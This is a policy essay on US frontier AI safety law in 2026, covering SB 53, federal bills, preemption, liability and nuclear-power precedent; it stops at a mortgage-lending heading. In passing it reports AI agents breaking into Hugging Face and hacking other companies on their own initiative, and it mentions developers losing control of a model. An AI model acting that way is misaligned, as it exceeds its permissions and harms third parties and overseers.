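A rule's scope is the set of developers, models and harms it covers. Its force is what the government can make a company do under it. California's SB 53 is narrow because it puts most of its duties on large frontier developers and deals only with catastrophes, and it is weak because it lets a company release any model that the company's own framework allows. The SAFE AI Act draft also concerns frontier AI but is strong, because the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Colorado's new law, which relies on notices, is broad and fairly weak. The White House's "minimally burdensome" standard could mean rules that are narrow, weak or both.

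Narrow rules are easier to enforce. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors who understand frontier models. It could station ten at each company if the law covered ten companies, but if the law covered 5,000, each inspector would have 50 to watch and would mostly read paperwork. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce it, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would be "just words on paper". A narrow law needs fewer staff, so the difficulty of enforcement is a reason to prefer strict rules for a few companies over lenient rules for many.

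A narrow law can miss some risks, though. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customize, leaving few guardrails. Its definition of harm can also be too narrow. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* jokes that a bill drafted by Anthropic seems to have no problem with $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. Any threshold is open to that criticism, but small incidents are often the only warning of large ones. OpenAI's agents killed nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. A law aimed only at catastrophes can still require companies to report near misses.

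### Do early rules target the wrong danger?

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has argued since his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should generally let people try new technologies and deal with harms as they appear. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which lawmakers would hold off on new AI rules. He reasons that legislators are bad at predicting how a technology will go wrong. They may write rules against a danger that never arrives, and those rules may remain in force while a different danger grows.

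The speed of AI progress makes this argument more persuasive. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A list of AI's dangers written at the start of that period would probably have left out agents that hack other companies on their own initiative. SB 53's drafters knew far more, but their definition of an incident still did not clearly cover such an attack.

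But that mistake made the law too lenient. Waiting also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is difficult. Thierer's approach avoids rules based on bad guesses, but it relies on accidents small enough to learn from. A government cannot recall an engineered virus after the first injuries, as it can a defective car.

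Waiting does not guarantee better rules either. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that if nobody works out good ways to control the speed of AI development now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later. The Commerce Department did something similar when, with no law written for dangerous models, it used export controls against Claude Fable 5.

Uncertainty about future dangers is a good reason to avoid writing detailed technical tests into a statute. Congress could instead let an agency update the tests, or make the law expire unless renewed. Neither requires a weak law. The law could still give an official the power to stop a model that fails the current test.

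### What do safety rules cost?

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, has argued on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech" that such costs protect big companies from competition. In 2025 it argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models.

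Suppose a safety law requires 50 extra staff who cost $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 5 percent for one that earns $500 million. A start-up with $10 million in revenue could not afford it.

The obvious answer is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 mostly does. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). It would not cover the start-up in the example.

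David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, thinks such limits are still too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that leading models take about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. He has a point, because with the computing threshold that low, companies are exempted mainly by the dollar limits, which measure size rather than danger. A business software company with $600 million in AI revenue could have the same duties as Anthropic even if its models were years behind. Congress could fix this without weakening the duties by raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, the figure used in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

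Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" could invite legal challenges, according to Broadband Breakfast. But if a few models could help someone start a pandemic, rules calibrated for risk would be much stricter for those models than for an AI that sorts email.

Patrick Hedger, policy director of NetChoice, another trade group, told the Washington Examiner that audits and data sharing could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets" at risk. The audits in the June draft applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so few entrepreneurs would face one. Still, an auditor with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves, and stolen model weights are a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Security rules for auditors would deal with this risk better than abolishing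 audits.

#### Is there evidence that state laws slow development?

There is very little evidence either way. No study appears to have measured what frontier safety rules cost developers, or whether a state law has delayed a model. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save $600 billion covers state AI laws in general and does not separate the cost of SB 53 from that of other laws, such as Colorado's old law on discrimination.

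SB 53 does not appear to have slowed AI development much in its first year. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, when the law had been in force for months. Nobody knows how fast it would have advanced without the law, but a severe burden would probably have been visible. This is weak evidence about stricter rules, since SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents that the leading ones already published. Mandatory testing before release would cost more, and a mandatory waiting period is meant to cause delay.

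The best-documented interruptions of 2026 had other causes. The Commerce Department's export letter kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, and in the fall Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by six weeks. The export letter is a warning to companies that want as few safety rules as possible, because the lack of a statute did not protect Anthropic from a costly and unpredictable government order.

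### Would slowing down help China?

Senator Cruz and the White House have argued that the United States must win the AI race. Applied to safety rules, the argument is that strict rules would slow American developers and let Chinese developers catch up. The most powerful models would then belong to a government that is hostile to the United States and may take fewer precautions, which would make the world more dangerous. If this is right, an American safety rule could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

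Many supporters of strict rules accept part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The argument matters more the longer a rule delays American developers. Reporting a stolen model takes hours. Protecting the weights from theft could extend the American lead, since China might otherwise steal them. The argument is strongest against waiting periods. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, and the law makes them wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next. If every wait delayed progress by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would be gone after three generations of models.

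The actual loss would probably be smaller. Developers could do other useful work while they waited, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. The United States can also slow China directly. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips and seek an agreement with China on safety. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. That could change if the lead shrank, so a waiting period should probably be easy to shorten.

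The third step is also doubtful for some kinds of catastrophe. A lead over China would not protect people if an American company lost control of a model, and a race gives developers on both sides a reason to skip precautions. The argument from China is therefore a serious objection to long mandatory delays, but a poor one to reporting duties, security standards or the power to stop a model that has already proved dangerous.

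### Can lawsuits deter a catastrophe?

Thierer and others who prefer to deal with harms after they appear rely heavily on existing law, including product liability and consumer protection. Victims could sue a developer that carelessly released a dangerous model, and fear of those lawsuits should make the developer careful in advance. This works well for ordinary accidents, partly because the company knows its own technology better than a regulator does and can choose the cheapest precautions.

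Liability works badly when the damage is more than the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". A company with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than $100 billion, whether it causes $100 billion in damage or $10 trillion.

Suppose such a company has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The value of the safeguard is the reduction in that chance, 0.0005, multiplied by the loss. The public's loss is all the damage, while the company's loss is capped at $100 billion.

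| Damage from the disaster | What the safeguard is worth to the public | What it is worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $50 million |
| $10 trillion | $5 billion | $50 million |

If the safeguard costs $200 million, the public would want the company to buy it in the last two cases, but the company would lose money by buying it in any of the four. In the $10 trillion case, fear of lawsuits gives the company only 1 percent of the incentive it should have.

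Under SB 53, anything over $1 billion in property damage counts as a catastrophe, and the company in the example could pay that amount 100 times over. So liability may work for the smallest disasters the law covers but fail for the largest.

The example overstates the deterrent effect of liability in one way, because it assumes that victims always win. In practice they would have to show that the model caused the disaster and usually that the developer was careless. If they succeeded half the time, the company's incentive would fall by a further half. But the example also leaves out other reasons for caution. Executives do not want to kill people or destroy their company, and they might die in the disaster too. However, they may also be optimistic about their product, and competition rewards that optimism.

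Courts could make liability stronger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that when an AI causes a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, the developer should pay punitive damages for the risk it took. The developer would then pay while it still has the money. Courts do not routinely do this now, so the proposal is an argument for changing liability law rather than relying on it as it stands. Anyone who relies on lawsuits should also oppose the White House's proposal to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's crimes.

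In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that the country needs safety rules "*in addition to* existing product liability rules", and that a company that obeys the rules should still be open to lawsuits. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June also rejects immunity for companies that comply. Keeping liability gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require.

### Disclosure and voluntary promises

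Disclosure rules cost little and do not require regulators to know which precautions are best. They can work if someone who reads the information can act on it. A customer who learns that a car has bad brakes can buy a different one. But if a company discloses that its model could help someone make a pathogen, nobody has to act on that information, and its customers may keep using the model because most of the danger falls on other people. Anthropic concedes in its framework that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI", though it also values the record that disclosure gives governments and outside evaluators.

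Developers could also restrain themselves. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission. They don't need it, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down alone. But a company that waits while its rivals carry on may lose customers and researchers to them. Two companies might both prefer that everyone wait, yet neither will wait if it expects the other to carry on. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's answer: "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

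The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. TechSpot describes it as a "morally binding" agreement that relies largely on companies to police themselves. A company can leave such an agreement when complying becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs the company to stay. Four leading developers had already weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at certain danger points.

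Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to the outside monitoring that Anthropic has accepted. Amodei compares this monitoring to bank supervision, but Karpf points out that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

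On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model from the time they started training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
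- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.
- An agency could hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the second and fifth parts of Amodei's plan together "close to a license to train", because the government could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's plan is therefore about as strong as any that a major developer has endorsed. OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for limits on AI the same day, but Parekh notes that it gave the government no role in enforcing them.

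Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. His reason, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, was that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses increasingly use. This objection concerns the plan's scope, and it would be much weaker if the law covered only the few companies at the frontier. Sacks came close to admitting this in October, when he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

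That draft is more suspect than the November plan. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that it set a computing threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million, and would have let courts halt a model for 45 days. According to TechSpot, the Commerce Department would first have had to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could have suspended a model. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

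Sacks thought the draft was too broad and Hashim thought it was too weak, and both could be right. A large developer that cares only about profit should prefer a broad, weak law to a narrow, strong one, because the broad, weak law would burden smaller rivals while barely restricting the developer itself.

Anthropic's defense is that the draft covered only some of its ideas. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that it "doesn’t include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

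The November plan is much stronger, so the charge of capture fits it less well. A power to block training would fall hardest on companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. But the plan is an outline. Anthropic's earlier ideas became weaker when the company turned them into a bill, and this plan could too.

Moving the threshold would probably not end the disagreement, because Sacks also doubts that the danger is serious enough to justify strong rules. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says the fear of AI is "becoming a panic". If he is right, even a narrow law could do more harm than it prevents. Whether he is right depends on how likely catastrophes are, not on Anthropic's motives.

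## Is one federal regulator safer than federal and state regulators together?

A single federal regulator is probably not safer than federal and state regulators together if the rules are equally strict. A federal regulator can do several things that a state cannot, so a good federal law would be safer than the existing state laws alone. But most of the arguments for federal regulation don't require Congress to preempt state laws. The best argument for preemption is political, because Congress may not pass any federal law without it.

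### What only the federal government can do

A duty that California imposes on training a frontier model affects people in other states, who cannot vote in California. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told a House hearing in 2025 that the federal government alone is responsible for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that the founders strengthened Congress partly because differing state rules hurt the economy and the national government under the Articles of Confederation could not deal with emergencies.

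It is odd for California, which has about one in nine Americans, to set the rules for everyone, but that objection is mainly about democracy. Texans are no less safe under California's rule if Congress would have written the same one. Safety becomes a concern when a state makes a mistake, because the mistake could affect models used everywhere.

Classified information bears more directly on safety. An op-ed published by Fox News argues that preventing the most serious risks takes expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has, and that states acting alone often have to settle for punishing companies after the harm. States can impose duties before any harm occurs, as SB 53 does, but the op-ed is mostly right about classified information. If intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group was using a particular model to design a pathogen, they could warn the Commerce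 Department that day, but they would have more trouble telling a state emergency office.

Federal agencies also have more experience writing technical rules. Bullock thinks no state agency can match what the Commerce Department has learned from decades of running complex programs. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, makes a cruder version of this argument. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto complained of state laws from "people who don't necessarily have the technical expertise," according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. But the fund's advocacy arm supports preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI, and federal expertise is not much use without rules to apply.

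#### Why build federal capacity early?

Bullock argues that Congress should start building a federal regulator now, even if its first rules are modest, because an agency cannot learn to regulate serious AI risks in a few months. AI could create grave national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two, and serious regulation might then be necessary. The federal government would almost certainly have to do it, because it has far more money and expertise than any state and is the only government that people could trust with such high-stakes projects.

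Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment supports the FRONTIER Act for a similar reason. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, he wrote that federal third-party evaluation would build capacity fast and give the government real insight into how laboratories use their models internally. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The United States has not moved quickly so far. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

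This is a strong argument for having a federal regulator, but it doesn't count against having state regulators too, since Congress could give CAISI money, staff and legal powers while leaving SB 53 in place.

Regulatory capacity is also useful only if officials want to use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the federal system, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. Bullock argues that even a badly run program would leave legal powers that a more worried official could use later. That's true, but those powers would help only if such an official took office in time to prevent a catastrophe.

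### What a second regulator adds

The main safety argument for keeping state power is that a second regulator might catch what the first one misses. For almost a year between the end of President Biden's reporting rules and the start of California's SB 53, no American law required developers to report to any government on the risks of frontier models. If SB 53 had already been in force, its reporting duties would have continued after the change of president.

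A federal agency might stop enforcing its rules because the industry has captured it or because the president orders it to stop. Congress can no longer count on an independent commission to resist such an order. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, as a reader's reply to Bullock points out. Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026) argues that blocking state enforcement can also reduce deterrence. A company has less to fear if it has to satisfy only one agency.

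A second regulator adds less safety if it misses the same problems as the first. For example, the three states define an incident in the same words, so any gap in that definition appears in all three laws. Each regulator may also be less careful because it assumes the other is watching.

Congress could get some of the benefit of a second regulator, without differing state rules, by letting states enforce the federal rules. The June draft of the Great American AI Act let state attorneys general seek penalties from companies that broke the federal rules, and Roll Call reported that they could also opt in to receive safety reports. But according to the Washington Examiner, the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. A state could therefore step in when the federal agency did nothing, but not when the agency brought a weak case that let the company off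 lightly.

#### Experiments and updates

States can also try out rules that Congress later adopts. Bullock observes that some of the June draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues that Congress should take over AI regulation gradually, preempting a narrow group of state laws once it knows what it wants to replace them with. Unsuccessful state laws are useful too. Colorado's first AI law was so unpopular with businesses that it built support for preemption before it took effect.

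State experiments reveal less about catastrophes than about ordinary harms. Researchers can compare traffic deaths in two states with different speed limits, but they can't make the same comparison for AI-assisted pandemics. States can only test how the rules operate, such as whether companies report what they should and whether auditors find anything. These tests can still teach Congress a lot. Within eight months of SB 53 taking effect, for example, the Hugging Face attack had exposed a gap in the law's definition of an incident. But the three state statutes are nearly identical, so together they test little more than one would alone. The main difference, Illinois's audit requirement, does not start until 2028.

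States have updated their AI laws faster than Congress has passed any. Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, cited Utah, which amended its AI law in 2025 to cover mental health chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes a statement from the advocacy group Encode AI, which also wanted to keep state legislators free to respond to new risks.

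A federal agency could be faster than either, though. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, while an agency with rulemaking power can revise a rule without waiting for legislators to vote. So a federal system might adapt faster than the states if Congress delegates enough power to an agency, and more slowly if it doesn't.

The bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 delegated very little. Hashim reports that it would have preempted the state frontier laws but would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing group, told Hashim that anyone who preempts many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time."

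### State power as a bargaining chip

AI companies want preemption, which gives safety advocates something to trade. In late 2025, Bullock calculated that Senate Republicans needed seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats could demand federal safety rules in exchange for their votes. If Congress preempted state laws first and promised federal rules later, the companies would already have what they wanted, and Congress would have less reason to pass those rules.

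In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht advised safety advocates to act soon and accept preemption of a somewhat wider range of state laws in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models. Leicht expected voters to care increasingly about jobs and children's safety, and expected politicians to respond with laws on those subjects, with little reason to include rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht therefore thought, in *The Night Before Preemption*, that waiting could block a bad deal but was much less likely to produce a good one.

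Events since then have partly contradicted Leicht, who doubted that alarming incidents would be enough to bring about frontier safety laws. After a year of such incidents, Congress had three serious bills by December 2026, and Hashim and colleagues call it "a remarkable shift" that none of them preempts stronger state laws. Advocates who refused the early trade now have better offers, though none has become law.

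There was also a real risk that Congress would trade preemption for rules on a different issue. In June 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described negotiations between the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn over a package that would combine preemption with children's online safety rules. Under a deal like that, states could lose their power over frontier models in exchange for rules that don't address catastrophic risk.

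### Could a 2026 law become a trap?

Bullock judged the June draft "net-negative" although it contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed. One of the main reasons was that state frontier laws have proved much easier to pass than federal ones, so a federal law that blocked them might lock in the ideas of 2026 while models grew more dangerous.

The argument depends on Congress failing to return to the subject. Congress can amend the statute, and a serious accident would make it much more willing to. But companies that liked the old law could keep it by blocking an amendment in one chamber or persuading the president to veto it. Relying on an accident to bring Congress back also defeats the purpose of a law meant to prevent accidents. So the worry is well founded, though it is weaker for a law that lets an agency strengthen the rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did this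 for the content of safety frameworks but not for the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers.

Companies also have reason to worry about lock-in. Bullock warns that if states cannot act as the dangers become obvious, pressure may build until Congress passes something far more costly than the state laws would have been.

#### Would an expiry date help?

With a sunset date, preemption ends and states can regulate again unless Congress renews it, whereas preemption without one lasts until Congress repeals it. Companies that want preemption to continue past the sunset date have to ask for renewal, and legislators can demand better rules in return.

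The date has to be early enough to matter. In November 2025, Bullock suggested that even three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier, but that two years might work for narrow categories of law.

Even with a sunset, Congress might extend the ban at the last minute without reconsidering it, and states might lose the staff they would need to start regulating again. In a Georgetown law journal article on the failed 2025 moratorium, Hung (2026) describes persistent pressure to centralize authority in ways that weaken states' capacity to regulate.

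The June draft would have ended CAISI's authority when preemption expired. It would be better to let preemption expire but keep the federal duties, so that states could add their own requirements to a federal minimum.

Making the federal rule a floor from the start avoids most of the problem, because states can add to an outdated rule without waiting for Congress. But companies want a single set of rules from a deal, and a floor gives them much less of that.

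### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured how many dangerous failures any of these regulatory systems would catch, so the numbers here are made up. A dangerous failure is a flaw in a company's precautions that could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose state laws alone miss 60 percent of these failures, a federal ceiling with no state laws behind it misses 40 percent, and a federal floor with state laws behind it misses 30 percent.

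The last figure assumes that the two levels of government share some blind spots. If their mistakes were unrelated, a failure would get past both only 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6).

On these numbers, the ceiling is much better than the status quo but worse than the floor. Anyone who cares only about preventing catastrophes should choose the floor if Congress would pass either one. If Congress would pass only the ceiling, they should accept it, because rejecting it would let 20 more failures in every 100 go unnoticed.

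The disagreement is therefore largely about what can pass. Suppose safety advocates could have the ceiling for certain, or hold out for a floor that has a probability *q* of passing. If the floor fails, only the state laws remain. The expected miss rate from holding out, in percent, is:

30*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 30*q*

This is below 40 only if *q* is more than two-thirds, which is a lot to expect of Congress. But the ceiling may not pass either. If its probability of passing is *r*, pursuing it gives an expected miss rate of 60 − 20*r*, so pursuing the floor is better whenever *q* is more than two-thirds of *r*. If the ceiling had a 30 percent chance of passing, the floor would need just over a 20 percent chance. Advocates can therefore reasonably hold out for a floor that will probably fail, as long as the ceiling would probably fail too.

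#### When the federal rule stands still

Suppose that Congress passes the ceiling and never updates it, so the rule misses more as models gain new abilities. Suppose also that the states, if left alone, would have kept revising their laws just fast enough to stay at 60 percent. The table shows the percentage of dangerous failures missed each year if the federal rule gets worse by 5 or 10 percentage points a year.

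| Year | Frozen ceiling, 5 points worse each year | Frozen ceiling, 10 points worse each year | States alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 55 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 6 | 65 | 90 | 60 |

The ceiling falls behind the states in year 6 if it decays slowly and in year 4 if it decays quickly. A three-year sunset that ended the whole federal system would come just in time in the fast case but a little early in the slow case, because the ceiling would still have been better than the states in year 4. If the sunset ended only preemption, an early date would do no harm, since the federal rule would stay in force alongside the state ones.

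The early years matter less if the number of dangerous AI failures grows over time. Suppose there are 100 in the first year and the number doubles every year. In the slow case, the ceiling catches 130 more failures over the first four years than the states would have. In year 6 alone, it catches 160 fewer, which more than cancels that gain.

These results depend on states continuing to update their laws while the federal government does not. If an agency kept the federal miss rate at 40 percent, the federal ceiling would never fall behind. If state laws also became outdated, the ceiling would stay ahead for longer. A legislator choosing between the two should therefore closely examine what the bill allows the agency to change.

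### How safety groups, states and sponsors judge the trade

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that technology firms praised the June draft and consumer groups criticized it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return."

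The first claim is fair for rules on how companies develop models, because for three years no state could have gone further than the federal law. The second is too strong. The draft offered licensed outside verifiers to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, which no state requires. But verifiers who look for catastrophic risks would do little for the child safety and civil rights laws that worried Haworth. Her complaint fits the White House's March framework better. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that the White House's framework would override state laws in the most important places and replace them with "essentially nothing."

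Groups concerned with catastrophic risk were also unhappy with the draft in June. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." According to Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), Demand Progress and more than 130 other civil society groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter."

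Several critics changed their minds when the sponsors narrowed preemption in the July bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but backed the July bill, according to *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office. Bullock, who had called the draft net-negative, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Encode AI, which had defended state power in 2025, considered it a step in the right direction. The July bill still set a ceiling on state rules for its three subjects, so these critics were apparently willing to accept a ceiling that covered little more than the federal rules did.

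Lori Trahan's office selected that praise, and some of it came with conditions. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes but objected that without a sunset clause, the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states."

State officials have mostly defended their power to regulate AI in general, without addressing whether they would trade their powers over catastrophic risk for a strong federal regulator. Days after the June draft came out, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said of a new law on AI in advertising that her state was "setting the rules of the road." Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment," Broadband Breakfast reported. Neither law is about catastrophes,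 so it is hard to tell whether these governors would accept the trade.

The sponsors of the July bill had different priorities. Jay Obernolte's office emphasized a uniform national standard and clear rules for developers. Trahan was more concerned with speed, and told reporters in June that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). She accepted a ceiling in June and July, when she needed a Republican partner, and switched to a floor in November, after Democrats had won both chambers. She is betting that the new majorities will help a floor more than losing Obernolte's support will hurt it. A floor would still need a bipartisan compromise, as Jung argued in June that preempting state laws would.

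## What happened when federal law displaced state safety rules in other fields?

Preemption went worst in mortgage lending, where a federal agency exempted banks from state protections without creating comparable federal ones. It went better in nuclear power, where a federal regulator existed before private companies could own a reactor. The laws on chemicals and car emissions divide power between the federal government and the states. The European Union's AI Act restricts what national governments can do, but it places heavier duties on developers of the largest models.

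| Field | Was a federal regulator working first? | Could victims still sue? | Who could update the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, eight years before private reactors | Yes, up to a cap | The federal regulator |
| Mortgages | It existed, but had no comparable rules | Under general law, but not under most state mortgage laws | The federal regulator or Congress |
| Chemicals | Preemption waits until the regulator has acted on each chemical | Yes | The federal regulator; states until it acts |
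| Car emissions | Federal standards and preemption arrived almost together | Mostly | The federal regulator; California with its permission |
| AI in the EU | Yes, for the largest models | Yes, mainly under national law | The European Commission, within limits |

### Nuclear power

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and in 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors licensed by the commission. States had no private reactors to regulate before then, so Congress had little state safety law to displace. In 1959 it let the commission transfer control of some less dangerous nuclear materials to states with compatible programs. Most states have since assumed that control, but the federal government kept control of reactors.

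States cannot add to the federal safety rules for nuclear plants. A federal appeals court held in 1971 that Minnesota could not set tighter limits on radioactive releases than the Atomic Energy Commission had, as *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2011) recounts. Courts now treat a state law as preempted if the state acted out of concern about radiation, or if the law directly and substantially affects the safety of building and running plants, according to Heflin's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2023).

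States could not regulate the safety of nuclear plants, but they kept their power over the economics of electricity. California used that power in 1976 to bar new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The utilities argued that this was really a safety rule. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban. It accepted California's explanation that plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, which made them a bad investment.

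The same thing could happen with AI. The White House's March 2026 framework would stop states from regulating AI development but let them decide where data centers go. A state that feared dangerous models could reject data centers, citing electricity prices. That would harm the industry much more than a reporting rule would, and probably do less for safety.

#### Lawsuits after an accident

Federal control of nuclear safety did not stop victims from suing. In 1974, plutonium from a federally licensed plant in Oklahoma contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there. A jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages, despite evidence that the company had complied with most federal regulations. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that federal law did not preempt the award. The majority acknowledged a "tension" between exclusive federal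 regulation and state damages, but thought Congress had knowingly accepted it.

The dissenters reasonably objected that Congress had kept the states out of nuclear safety because it doubted their technical expertise, yet a state jury could now punish a company for precautions that federal experts had accepted. An AI developer could raise the same objection if a licensed verifier approved its safeguards and a jury later found them reckless. But ruling the other way in 1984 would have left victims with very little, because Congress had created no federal remedy for them.

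Congress had also provided for compensating accident victims. A 1957 law could require nuclear operators to carry up to $60 million in private insurance for each accident, and the government added $500 million. All the victims of one accident could together recover no more than that $560 million. In 1966, Congress let the commission make operators waive certain defenses after an unusually serious accident, including the defense that they were not at fault. A similar system for AI would help victims whose losses exceeded what a developer could pay, but it would do little to make developers more careful about the largest disasters, because the cap limits what they can lose.

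State law also continued to protect some employees. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a nuclear laboratory technician who had reported safety problems could sue her employer under state law.

#### How well did it work?

No member of the public is known to have died from radiation from an American commercial reactor, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. This is only limited evidence that preemption improved safety, because federal licensing was also strict and there were no state-regulated reactors to compare.

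The Atomic Energy Commission also had a conflict of interest, because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department, which would regulate frontier AI under the FRONTIER Act, also has the job of promoting American industry.

A single set of safety rules did not guarantee growth either. Heflin describes a long dormancy in the nuclear industry and attributes it partly to construction costs, politics and accidents. Only two new reactors started operating between 1996 and July 2023.

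### Mortgage lending

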